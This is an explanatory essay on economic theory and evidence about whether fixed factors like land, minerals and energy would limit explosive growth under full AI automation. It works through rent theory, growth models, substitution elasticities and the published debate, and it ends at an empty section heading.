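# Land, Energy and Resource Rents as Limits on Explosive Growth from AI

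## Fixed factors, rents and explosive growth: the basic ideas

Economists have begun to study full automation, in which artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do every task involved in making goods. Robots would then build factories, power stations and more robots, and the economy could grow about as fast as its machines could copy themselves. But robots cannot make more land, add copper to the Earth's crust or make the sun brighter, so something other than labour would presumably run short. This raises the questions of which input that would be, whether the shortage would stop growth or only slow it, and who would own the scarce input once its price had risen.

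### Explosive growth, and why labour prevents it today

Explosive growth means growth in world output of about 30% a year or more. Davidson (2021) used this threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It is roughly ten times the recent growth rate of about 3%. At 30% a year, world output would double in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

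The 30% figure follows a historical pattern. In the long-run data that Davidson used, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be another tenfold increase, though the early figures are much the weakest. Davidson explains the long acceleration as a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. The loop broke around 1880 because families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Machines and technology kept accumulating with output, but labour no longer did, and growth in those countries settled at a steady rate.

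*Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also argues that labour is probably the only key input that today's economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. A country therefore gains little from building factories much faster than its workforce grows, because it would lack the workers to staff them.

Full automation removes that obstacle because the economy can then manufacture labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), treats the chips and robots that replace workers as ordinary, fairly cheap capital goods. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, though it would take longer after counting electricity, repairs and computing. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce,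 but an automated economy could reinvest most of its output in more machines. Binder estimates that its physical output could double about once a year.

None of this shows that explosive growth will happen. Davidson called it plausible but far from certain, and Epoch AI thought it about as likely as not this century. Economists have mostly been more doubtful. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, although the survey included no information about what advanced AI might do.

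### What the economy can make more of

A reproducible factor is an input that the economy can make more of, such as machines, robots, power plants and chips. A fixed factor is an input that the economy cannot make more of. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) makes the same distinction in its growth model, where people accumulate capital by saving and investing but cannot create natural resources.

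Whether an input is fixed depends on the time period. Almost everything is in fixed supply over a week, but rather little is over twenty years. A useful test is whether there would be more of the input after its price had stayed high for a decade.

The supply of farmland is nearly fixed. Farmers can drain a field, fertilise it or clear forest to extend it, but this adds capital to land that already existed. Malthus, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Progress of Rent* (1815), compared the soil to "a great number of machines" given to mankind by nature, all improvable but of very unequal power. Fields stay unequal because nobody can copy the best one, as a manufacturer can with the best machine in a factory.

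A copper deposit is harder to classify. Nobody made the ore, so the deposit is a fixed factor, while the shaft, the trucks and the smelter around it are all reproducible. Mining also depletes the deposit, whereas farming need not deplete a field. But the metal survives, and Eden and Kuruc suggest that minerals like lithium would eventually be held in products and recycled from one to the next, though they admit that perfect recycling is an idealisation. High prices also increase the supply of copper, because they make it worthwhile to prospect and to mine poorer ore. The crust holds a fixed amount of copper, but in the market this scarcity appears as rising costs rather than an abrupt end to supply.

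Gas turbines are reproducible but slow to build. A power company that must wait years for delivery may well see them as scarcer than copper, but they are made from metal, factory time and skilled work, and under full automation machines could supply the last two. Buyers have to wait because the makers' factories are full, new factories take time to build, and makers will not build them until they believe the orders will keep coming.

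Advanced chips are also reproducible, and slow to build for the same reason. But very few firms know how to design or make the best ones. A high chip price can therefore come from factories running at capacity or from a lack of competitors, and buyers cannot easily tell which.

### Ricardo's theory of rent

The English economist David Ricardo gave the classic account of what the owner of a fixed factor earns in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He defined rent as what the landlord receives for the use of "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". The amount depends on how much better the land is than the worst land still worth farming.

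As an example, an invented village has three plots of equal size, A, B and C, each split among several owners so that none of them can set the price. Working each plot costs $3,000 a year, which covers wages, seed, tools and an ordinary profit for the farmer. That outlay yields 10 tonnes of grain on A, 7.5 on B and 6 on C.

While the village needs less than 10 tonnes, part of A lies idle. No owner can charge for land when the field next door is free, so rent is zero and grain sells at its cost of $300 a tonne. When the village grows too large for A to feed, the price of grain rises until it reaches $400, at which point the 7.5 tonnes from B just cover their $3,000 cost. The crop from A now sells for $4,000, so farmers will bid up to $1,000 for the right to work A instead of B, and the owners of A collect this as rent. When the price reaches $500, C comes into use and B begins to earn rent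 too.

| Plots in use | Price per tonne | Rent on A | Rent on B | Rent on C | Rent as share of crop value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $0 | – | – | 0% |
| A and B | $400 | $1,000 | $0 | – | 14% |
| A, B and C | $500 | $2,000 | $750 | $0 | 23% |

The owners of A did nothing to earn their $2,000. Their soil is no better than it was, and the rent exists only because the village also has to farm worse soil. It also follows that high grain prices cause high rent, not the reverse. A factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of one input. The last column shows land's factor share, which rises as the village starts farming poorer land.

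If there were no plot D, the price could keep rising past $500 and even C would earn rent. An economy that doubles every year or two might reach its last usable plot quite quickly. Rent also arises from differences other than fertility. A building site near a railway station earns rent over a site an hour away, and an oil field that is cheap to pump earns rent over the costliest field still in production.

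### Three kinds of income that resemble rent

In everyday speech, rent is whatever a tenant pays a landlord, and Ricardo complained that people confused it with the interest and profit on capital. He compared two adjoining farms of the same size and fertility, one of which has good farm buildings. The farm with the buildings costs more to lease, but the extra payment is the ordinary return on the money spent on the buildings. Without that return nobody would build or maintain barns, whereas the field would still be there if its owner received nothing. Economists therefore now usually define rent as payment to the owner of an input above what is needed to keep that input in use.

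Inputs that are slow to build can earn what the English economist Alfred Marshall called a quasi-rent, which is the income from an old investment whose supply cannot change for the moment. Marshall argued in *On Rent* (1893) that most of the difference between rent and interest depends on "the length of the period which we have in view". Over a longer period, he explained in *Principles of Economics*, the same income is the price that people require for making such investments at all. Suppose a gas turbine costs $100 million to make, including ordinary profit, and a power company pays $130 million for one while the factories are full. The extra $30 million is a quasi-rent. It lasts until a new factory opens, and it gives somebody a reason to build that factory.

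Monopoly profit is also income above cost, but it arises because a seller chooses to supply less than it could, or because a patent keeps other sellers out. Competition does not erode it, since nobody else can add capacity. A chip maker's earnings may contain an ordinary return on its factory, a quasi-rent and some monopoly profit, and the company's accounts do not separate them. Forecasts depend on the split, because a quasi-rent should fade as new factories open, while the rent on good land can last as long as people want the land.

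In his 1848 chapter *On Rent*, John Stuart Mill saw why this sort of income causes political trouble. He wrote that landowners were the only class of any size with a claim on production through owning something that nobody had produced.

### How much income goes to land and resources now

Eden and Kuruc put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at less than 5%, and at about 3% in 2019. They count fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, and they find no trend since 1970, a period in which world population doubled. In a competitive market, a factor's share of income also measures how much output depends on it at the margin, so with a 3% share, 1% more natural resources would raise world output by only about 0.03%. That estimate applies to today's mix of inputs and might not hold for an economy with a hundred times as many machines on the same land.

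The main official source for resource rents is the World Bank's *Total natural resources rents (% of GDP)*, which leaves out farmland. The Bank subtracts the average cost of producing each commodity from its price and multiplies the difference by the quantity extracted or harvested. Its reasoning, reproduced by Our World in Data, is close to Ricardo's. Competition expands the supply of produced goods until excess profit disappears, but it cannot do that for resources in fixed supply. These rents came to 2.02% of world gross domestic product (GDP) in 2019, according to IndexMundi's *World* page. Oil made up 1.30 points of that, and all the minerals in the count, including copper and iron, made up 0.18. The gap between 2% and Eden and Kuruc's 3% suggests that farmland rents are roughly 1% of world income.

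Other studies find much larger shares. *Natural capital and aggregate income growth* (Manning and Barbier, 2024) reports averages of 9.1% in developing countries and 4.8% in developed ones, based on 99 countries between 2001 and 2015. It also cites an earlier study by Sturgill that found 30% and 16% for the year 2000, with individual countries ranging from 6% to 55%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of average. In an unweighted average of countries, a small oil exporter counts as much as the United States. The data page *Natural resources income* gives an unweighted average of 6.83% of GDP across 186 countries for 2021. That is more than three times the world figure for 2019, and the two-year difference probably explains only part of the gap. The year also matters, mainly because of oil. The World Bank's world series was 6.13% in 1980 and 0.93% in 1998. Researchers also use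 different methods, with some adding up yearly rents and others inferring them from the market value of the land and deposits.

The most serious gap is urban land, which the World Bank, Eden and Kuruc, and Manning and Barbier all leave out. Manning and Barbier assign to physical capital whatever income is left after labour and the counted resources, so their capital share includes the rent on city sites. The combined share of land and resources must therefore be higher than 3%, perhaps much higher, given the price of sites in large cities.

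### Rate limits and level limits

Scarce inputs can constrain growth in two different ways. One is a rate limit, which constrains how fast output can grow now. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives the example of the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns the fast spin of a motor into the slow, exact movement of a robot's joint. Existing factories make enough reducers for roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current robot output. The limit does not bind yet, but a sudden boom would reach it and have to wait for new factories.

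A level limit caps how large output can become, no matter how slowly it grows. Energy is the usual example. Epoch AI, in its review of the growth arguments, estimates that world energy use could expand about 1,000-fold and concludes that such limits leave a lot of room for growth.

How long the margin lasts depends on how fast the economy grows. If energy use rose in step with output, a 1,000-fold margin would last over 230 years at 3% annual growth, about 26 years at 30%, and ten years if the economy doubled every year. Efficiency gains, which Epoch AI expects to be substantial, would extend these times, but explosive growth could still reach the limit within one working life.

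## Does a fixed factor stop growth? The argument step by step

Even if explosive growth could reach the limits of the world's energy supply within one working life, it might still get started. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) make the physical case for such limits in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. When energy demand grows at a steady rate, the time until the Earth's sources run out is inversely proportional to that rate. They think AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3% a year to 15%, and they write that this would shrink timelines of several millennia to decades. Their rule seems to imply a smaller change, since demand that grows five times as fast reaches the limit in a fifth of the time, which would turn 2,000 years into 400.

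In any case, knowing when energy would run out does not settle how fast the economy would grow until then. Economists have a different argument, in which nothing has to run out:

1. Output requires a fixed factor, such as land.
2. The economy can accumulate all the other inputs.
3. While the fixed factor stays constant, each addition to the other inputs raises output by less than the one before.
4. So growth comes to an end.

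Falling returns alone do not force growth to end. The extra output from each new machine could fall forever and still be high enough that people keep building machines. The argument also leaves out technical progress.

### Two premises that both sides accept

Hardly anybody denies that output needs a fixed factor. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think explosive growth quite possible, but they grant that resource constraints must eventually stop output from becoming arbitrarily large. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, list land, space, minerals and solar radiation as fixed, and suggest that matter or energy may be the ultimate scarcity. But needing some land doesn't mean needing twice as much land to double output. A factory owner can add a storey and a farmer can add fertiliser, so the strength of the argument depends on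 how far other inputs can replace the fixed factor.

People who expect explosive growth and people who think land will prevent it both assume full automation, because only then can the economy accumulate every input except land. If that assumption failed, for example because voters insisted on human judges and doctors, growth would be slow for reasons unrelated to land.

That leaves the claim about falling returns, which needs a model.

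### A model economy with one fixed factor

Under full automation, the economy in Korinek and Suh's model produces

Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1−α)

- Y is output in a year.
- K is the stock of reproducible capital.
- L is human labour. It stands beside K in the brackets because a worker and a unit of capital can do the same jobs equally well.
- M is the fixed factor (the letter stands for minerals or matter).
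- A is productivity, meaning how much output the economy gets from given inputs.
- α is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market it is the fraction of income that goes to capital and labour together, so 1 − α is the factor share of M.

In this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the factor share of M never changes, however scarce M becomes. That would be wrong if other inputs could replace land much more or much less easily than the formula implies.

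Doubling K, L and M together doubles output. Doubling K and L on the same M does not. If M has a 10% share, output rises by a factor of 2^0.9, which is an increase of 87%. The shortfall shows up in the return on capital, R, which is the extra yearly output from one more unit of K. Differentiating the formula for Y gives

R = αA × (M / (K + L))^(1−α)

The return therefore depends on how much M there is per machine. Each doubling of K + L halves M per machine and multiplies R by 2^−(1−α). If M's share is 10%, R falls by about 7% with each doubling.

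Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of capital wears out each year (δ = 0.1) and that people are impatient enough to want a return of at least 4% a year for putting off consumption (ρ = 0.04). A machine is therefore worth adding only while its return R is above ρ + δ = 0.14. As the capital stock K grows, R falls towards 0.14, and once it gets there people replace worn-out machines but add no new ones. Their Proposition 10 proves that the economy settles at a finite capital stock.

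Without M, the formula becomes Y = A(K + L), and the return is A, which is set at 0.5, no matter how many machines there are. Growth settles at (A − ρ − δ)/η, where η = 2 measures how much people dislike changes in their consumption over time. This gives (0.5 − 0.14)/2, or 18% a year for ever, which is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Growth would reach 30% if A were 0.74.

### How far off the end would be

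So a fixed factor does stop growth in this model, and any positive share is enough. How long that takes depends almost entirely on the size of the share. Setting R equal to ρ + δ and solving gives the stock at which accumulation stops:

K + L = M × (αA / (ρ + δ))^(1/(1−α))

With M = 1 and a 10% share, this is (0.45/0.14)^10, or about 118,000. With a 30% share it is (0.35/0.14)^3.33, or about 21. The last column of the table counts doublings from K + L = 5.6, the starting point in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

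| Share of the fixed factor | Fall in the return on capital with each doubling of K + L | Growth in K + L that halves the return | K + L when accumulation stops | Doublings to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1,000,000-fold | 41 billion | 33 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,000-fold | 118,000 | 14 |
| 30% | 19% | 10-fold | 21 | 2 |

The fourth column is useful only for comparing rows, because its levels depend on the choice of units, on setting M to 1, and on a value of A that Korinek and Suh picked for a model without M. Doubling A would multiply the 10% figure by about 1,000 and the 30% figure by about 10. An economy with a 30% share has almost no room to grow by accumulation, while one with a 5% share has more room than it could ever use.

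Today's figures suggest that the upper rows of the table apply. Eden and Kuruc estimate the natural resource share at under 5%, and adding urban land might bring it to about 10%. These figures don't show whether the share would stay there after so much accumulation.

The 14 doublings in the middle row would also raise output nearly 8,000-fold on the same land and minerals. That is far more than the thousandfold margin in Epoch AI's estimate for energy, so output per unit of energy would have to rise a great deal. Using the Cobb-Douglas form means assuming that it can rise without limit, which is probably the weakest point of the calculation.

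Growth would also fall below explosive rates long before it stopped. Suppose A were high enough for consumption to grow at 50% a year at first, with the other parameters unchanged. The growth rate would drop below 30% after about two doublings of capital if the fixed factor's share were 30%, six if it were 10%, and twelve if it were 5%. At these rates, six doublings would take roughly eleven years and twelve would take a little over twenty.

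### What happens to wages

M hurts wages more than output. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy where M has a 10% share and AI takes over a constant fraction of tasks each year, so some work always remains for people. Without M, output grows at about 2% a year and wages rise with it indefinitely. With M, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The economy then slowly approaches its final capital stock.

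The reason is that automation and saving have opposite effects on wages. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into fewer and fewer tasks, while saving funds new machines that make the remaining human tasks more valuable. When M lowers the return on capital, people build fewer machines, so the first effect outweighs the second and wages fall, even though automation never reaches every task.

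The final wage is ρ + δ, or 0.14 in the model's units, compared with 0.5 under full automation without M. It does not depend on the amount of M or on M's share. Labour's final share of income is αL/(K + L), which is less than 0.001% when M's share is 10%.

These results assume that A stays constant, and so leave out every kind of technical progress except automation itself.

### Adding technical progress

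Output per person in the rich countries has kept growing at about 2% a year, even though labour stopped growing with output around 1880. Labour takes about two-thirds of income, a far bigger share than land. Growth continued because better technology kept raising what each worker could produce. Without it, returns to capital per worker would have fallen until growth stopped.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that they revised in 2025, point out that an automated economy on fixed land has the same structure as the standard growth model of Robert Solow, with land in the place of labour. Let g_A be the growth rate of productivity and g_Y that of output. Labour soon becomes negligible, so g_Y equals g_A plus α times the growth rate of capital. In a steady state capital grows as fast as output, which gives g_Y = g_A + αg_Y, and therefore

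g_Y = g_A / (1 − α)

A smaller land share means a larger multiplier on technical progress. Capital now takes about a third of income, so growth of 2% in output per person corresponds to a g_A of about 1.3%. If full automation left g_A at 1.3%, output would grow at about 27% a year with a 5% land share, 13% with a 10% share and a little over 4% with a 30% share. Trammell and Korinek make the same point for the 5% case, where automation raises the growth rate more than tenfold even though land is fixed and research is no faster.

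But growth can take a very long time to reach the steady rate. If people save a constant fraction of income, the gap between the actual growth rate and the steady rate closes by a fraction of about (1 − α)(g_Y + δ) each year. With a 5% share that is less than 2% a year, so half of the gap would remain after nearly four decades. For most of that time the economy would grow at whatever pace its machines could copy themselves, which might be faster or slower than 27%.

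Trammell and Korinek find that if machines substitute perfectly for workers, the wage stagnates in the steady state even as A grows. Savers keep building machines until the return falls to the level they require, and a worker can earn no more than a machine. Wages can still rise if machines are imperfect substitutes and land's share is small enough.

### When AI does the research

So far productivity has grown at a pace set from outside the model. Under full automation machines would also do the research, and more machines would mean more research. Suppose that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^r. If research effort grows in line with the stock of machines, then A = BK^r, where B is a constant. Substituting this into the production function and ignoring human labour gives

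Y = B K^r K^α M^(1−α) = B M^(1−α) K^(α+r)

If the economy invests a constant fraction s of its output, and setting aside wear and tear, capital grows at the rate

sY / K = s B M^(1−α) K^(r−(1−α))

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so the growth rate rises with K if r, the research return, is greater than 1 − α, the share of the fixed factor. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if r is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of machines leaves less land per machine, which lowers the return on capital, but it also brings new technology that raises the return. Growth accelerates when the second effect is larger.

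This shortcut leaves out the time research takes to produce results. Trammell and Korinek use a fuller model, in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and find the same boundary. They conclude that a resource share below 5% would not prevent accelerating growth, as long as machines do more than a negligible part of the research.

The best-known estimate of r comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much research effort the United States has needed to keep its productivity growing. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 from that work, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. At that value, growth accelerates if the fixed factor's share is below 32%, or equivalently if the returns to scale on reproducible inputs are above 0.68. Each doubling of capital would raise the growth rate by about 21% with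 a 5% share, 16% with a 10% share, and only about 1% with a 30% share. In the last case, a small error in r or the share could turn acceleration into slowdown.

Other estimates of r are higher. Trammell and Korinek cite work that puts it near 0.6 after adjusting for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grow. They also infer a value of about 5 for semiconductors alone, assuming that industry has not benefited from advances elsewhere. But research may also need serial experiments, which more machines cannot speed up, or data that only real production generates. If these limits held productivity growth constant, the steady growth formula g_A/(1 − α) would apply again.

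In one extension of Korinek and Suh's paper, automated research sends output to infinity in a finite time (economists call this a singularity), and in another the fixed factor stops growth. They write that a model with both effects is beyond their scope, and they expect fixed factors to hold back research as well as production. The limit on research may matter less than it seems. Suppose research spending is a constant share of output, which itself depends on land. Then A is proportional to Y^r, so Y is proportional to K^(α/(1−r)), and Y again grows faster than K whenever r is greater than 1 − α.

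*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several research sectors that feed one another, where higher output also funds more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation advances quickly enough. However, this finding applies to bottlenecks that automation can clear, and automation cannot increase the supply of land.

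Output cannot become infinite, so the Cobb-Douglas form must break down somewhere. Trammell and Korinek suspect that resources would eventually become a tighter bottleneck and take a rising share of income. In their account, growth would start to slow only once that share exceeded r, and if both production and research were automated soon, growth would still accelerate for a substantial period first.

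### How much room the evidence leaves

Critics seldom quantify these limits, which is one of Erdil and Besiroglu's main complaints. Some critics assert that physical limits would stop growth soon after full automation, but they do not estimate how much growth could accelerate before then. The limits would prevent explosive growth only if they took effect early enough to keep growth below 30% a year.

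Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth rates have risen about thirtyfold, or one and a half orders of magnitude, since the agricultural era, and that one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. From this they estimate a chance of about 40% that another bottleneck appears before growth accelerates by a further factor of ten. This is a rule of thumb based on a single case. The earliest figure in Davidson's series implies a hundredfold rise in growth rates up to 1900, which gives 33% under the same formula.

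Growth accelerated for thousands of years in economies based mainly on farming, where land was fixed and must have mattered far more than it does now. Davidson notes that models of this long acceleration usually keep their increasing returns even when they include a fixed input like land, because several people can use the same idea at once. Trammell and Korinek add that the economist Michael Kremer used the same equations in 1993, with population in place of capital, to explain population growth over a million years. This is decent evidence that a fixed factor need not prevent acceleration, but not evidence about how fast growth can accelerate, since these accelerations took centuries or millennia.

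Besides the thousandfold margin for energy, Erdil and Besiroglu count about 1.5 million square kilometres of built-up land out of some 100 million that are habitable. Land is the tighter constraint, but even if efficiency never improves, it leaves room for output to grow about 67-fold, or roughly two orders of magnitude. They say this would permit explosive growth if the transition took 20 years or less. That looks slightly generous, since output growing 30% a year would increase a hundredfold in about 17.5 years and 67-fold in about 16. Either way, on their most pessimistic assumption explosive growth could last for well over a decade.

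They also ask whether the capital stock could grow fast enough. China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in individual years. An economy with AI to help it build would need to double China's best rate, which they do not find far-fetched.

They conclude that fixed factors are unlikely to block explosive growth, with a probability substantially below the 40% from the historical rule. But they concede that the acceleration after full automation might be short and end before growth reached 30%.

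### Hammond's doubts

Samuel Hammond responds to the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He considers them useful as thought experiments but limited in method, and several of his objections concern fixed factors.

One objection is that the models depend on α being exactly 1. If α is exactly 1, growth goes on forever, but if it is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually end growth. This is a fair criticism of the 18% result, which a fixed factor of any size would overturn. But diminishing returns take 14 doublings of capital to end growth in one case and 2 in another, so an α slightly below 1 makes little difference for a long time. The condition for acceleration with automated research does not require α to be 1.

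Hammond also doubts that the research return, r, would stay at 0.32, and expects it to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough, because adding more AI researchers runs into diminishing returns, as adding more of anything else does. Hammond compares this to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant labour has made each worker's contribution very small. The analogy is imperfect, since migrants in Qatar arrive without a matching increase in machines and buildings, whereas under full automation all the reproducible inputs grow together. The point about research is stronger, because nobody knows how r behaves when research effort is a thousand times larger than today's. How much a decline in r matters depends on the fixed factor's share. With a 5% share, r could lose five-sixths of its value before growth stopped accelerating, and with a 10% share it could lose two-thirds. With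 a 30% share, even a small decline would stop the acceleration.

Increasing returns in one industry may also not produce increasing returns overall. In Hammond's example, a pizzeria can keep getting better at making pizza, but once customers have had enough and want hamburgers, those improvements may not help. This seems right for single industries, and it is a reason to distrust the figure of 5 for semiconductors. It is a weaker objection to 0.32, which is an estimate for the whole American economy.

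Another objection draws on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, which Hammond cites. Philippon finds that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, with only one break in 130 years of American data, around 1930. If that continued, g_A would shrink as A rose, and output growth would fall too, because g_Y is g_A divided by the fixed factor's share. AI might then raise the yearly amount once, as electricity did, without making growth accelerate. But people did the research over those 130 years, and their numbers could not rise in step with output. Philippon's finding is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which the number of researchers could grow with output.

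Hammond is least persuaded by the comparison with China, which grew from a much lower base. A person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. China could also copy technology that already existed elsewhere, so its record shows little about how fast the technological frontier can advance. But Erdil and Besiroglu use China only as evidence that a country can expand its stock of factories, housing and power plants by 10% or 15% a year, and a low base matters less for that claim. Still, no large economy has come close to growing 30% a year.

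Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but cannot imagine sustained growth of 30% a year even with cheap fusion power. The more growth accelerated, the sooner the economy would reach its new ceiling. The same happens in Korinek and Suh's model when productivity is constant. However, Hammond gives no figure for the fixed factor's share, and without one we cannot tell whether the ceiling is two doublings away or thirty.

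## How easily other inputs can replace land and resources

The formula behind those counts of doublings assumes that the fixed factor's share of income stays constant, however scarce the factor becomes. If the share rises with scarcity, the ceiling is much lower, and if it falls, there may be no ceiling. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative price changes.

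Suppose the rent on land rises by 10% relative to the price of machines. If firms respond by using about 5% less land per machine, σ is 0.5, and they end up spending more on land relative to machines. If they use about 20% less, σ is 2, and they end up spending relatively less on land. When σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the higher rent and the smaller quantity cancel out, so relative spending doesn't change.

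### A tenfold expansion on the same land

Economists usually express this with the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

Y = [θM^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−θ)X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, M is the fixed factor and X is all other inputs combined, each measured as a multiple of its starting level. θ is the fixed factor's initial share of income. The exponents are undefined at σ = 1, but the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form as σ approaches 1.

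Suppose a fixed factor M has a 10% share and stays at 1 while the other inputs, X, rise from 1 to 10. With σ = 0.5, all the exponents equal −1, so output is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) = 1/0.19, or about 5.3 times its starting level. As X keeps rising, 0.9/X shrinks towards zero and output approaches a limit of 1/0.1, or ten times its starting level.

| σ | Output after other inputs rise 10-fold | Fixed factor's share then | Output after they rise 100-fold | Fixed factor's share then | Highest possible output |
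|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 53% | 9.2 | 92% | 10 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 10% | 63 | 10% | no limit |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3% | 83 | 1% | no limit |

After the tenfold expansion, each unit of the other inputs has a tenth as much land to work with. Firms will produce this way only if the price of land relative to the other inputs has risen by a factor of 10^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. That factor is 100 when σ is 0.5, 10 when it is 1 and about 3 when it is 2. Landowners began with $1 for every $9 that went to everyone else. With σ = 0.5, land's relative price rises a hundredfold while its relative quantity falls to a tenth, so landowners now receive $10 for every $9 that goes to everyone else, or 53% of income.

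Limited substitution reduces the growth rate more than it reduces the level of output. Suppose the economy reinvests a constant fraction of output, nothing wears out, and the other inputs initially grow at 50% a year, so that output grows at 45%. Once the other inputs have grown tenfold, output growth would be about 42% a year with σ = 2, 36% with σ = 1 and 12% with σ = 0.5. Once they have grown a hundredfold, the rates would be 41%, 28% and less than 1%.

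A σ just below one is much less restrictive. The ceiling on output is (1/θ)^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 10,000 times the starting level when σ = 0.8. Growth in the example would still drop to about 17% by the time output had grown a hundredfold.

If σ is above one, the argument that a fixed factor must end growth fails even without technical progress. Korinek and Suh's proof relies on the return on capital falling until it is no longer worth adding machines. If σ = 2 and the fixed factor starts with 10% of income, the return never falls by more than a tenth, however many machines people build.

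But σ above one also implies that the economy could produce with no land or energy, which is absurd if taken literally. Robert Solow wrote in 1974 that the world "can, in effect, get along without natural resources" if other inputs can replace them very easily. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly disputed this for decades. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* agrees with them, arguing that every economy has to draw energy and matter from its surroundings. Recycling needs energy too, so the speed at which nature regenerates resources would still cap growth. Both positions can be right over different ranges, since a σ of 2 might describe the next hundredfold expansion well and still fail eventually.

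### Estimates for land and natural resources

In a preliminary draft, *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, Weil and Wilde (2009) estimated σ by comparing about 50 countries. People in richer countries have more capital, schooling and technology for each hectare. If natural resources also take a smaller share of income there, other inputs must be replacing them easily, and σ must be above one.

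In the simplest regression, income 1% higher goes with a resource share about 0.4% lower, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.66. Controlling for each country's natural endowment raises this to 2.22. Weil and Wilde then used schooling, investment and the quality of institutions to isolate differences in income that resources had not caused. This gave 2.56 and 2.17 without the endowment controls. With them, it gave −13.4 and 11.5, but the standard errors of 42 and 27 make these estimates too imprecise to be informative. They settled on a value of around two. They also cite William Nordhaus and James Tobin, who got 2.02 for land from American data for 1909 to 1958.

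An elasticity of substitution of two is probably too high for the world economy. A rich country can import grain and oil, which makes its own land look easy to replace, but the world as a whole cannot import. Weil and Wilde mention this possibility but do not pursue it. People also spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer, so land's share of income can fall even if nothing replaces land in growing food.

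It is also hard to estimate σ from the past because few changes have been large enough. Weil and Wilde calculate that halving the population of a country with a 30% resource share would raise income per person by 18% if σ = 0.5, 23% if σ = 1 and 26% if σ = 2. Economists would struggle to tell these results apart in real data. The same three values give very different results once the other inputs have risen a hundredfold.

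Eden and Kuruc found that the world's resource share stayed flat while population doubled, and they infer that it is unlikely to grow much in the long run. If σ were 0.5 and the world had kept using the same quantity of resources, doubling the other inputs would have raised a 3% share to nearly 6%. The flat share is therefore evidence against a low σ, but it is weak evidence because the world also mined, pumped and harvested more each year.

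### Energy in the short and the long run

The evidence on energy is better, because energy prices have jumped several times for reasons that had little to do with how firms use energy. Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, use oil supply disruptions as natural experiments to measure how much American businesses changed their fossil energy use per unit of output when energy became more expensive. For 1976 to 2022, they estimate a σ between energy and other inputs of 0.026 within a quarter, and their robustness checks give values from 0.006 to 0.045. They can firmly reject a σ of one but not a σ of zero.

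*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) estimates nearly the same elasticity of substitution, 0.02, by fitting a growth model to postwar American data. Energy's share of income follows the price of energy almost exactly, which can happen only if firms keep buying about the same quantity when the price changes. At that elasticity, an economy with a 5% energy share and a fixed supply of energy could raise its output by only about 6%, even with unlimited machines.

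Energy appears easier to replace with equipment over decades than from year to year. Çakır Melek and Orak (2021), in *The Income Share of Energy and Substitution*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, study the United States from 1963 to 2019. The stock of equipment grew about 80-fold over that period, partly because its quality improved, yet the income share of fossil energy moved between 1% and 8% with no clear trend. They regress the ratio of equipment income to energy spending on the ratio of equipment to energy and find an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1.11. Using year-to-year changes in the same data, they find 0.5.

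In their model, energy's share would have risen to more than four times its early-1960s value if equipment had not been able to replace energy in this way. This episode is the closest thing to a historical test of whether a scarce input limits a large expansion, and energy did not stop it. But the estimated σ of 1.11 between equipment and energy is only just distinguishable from one, and the same model puts σ between skilled workers and the combination of equipment and energy at 0.72. Nobody knows what that second figure would be with AI in place of the workers.

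### Why substitution takes time

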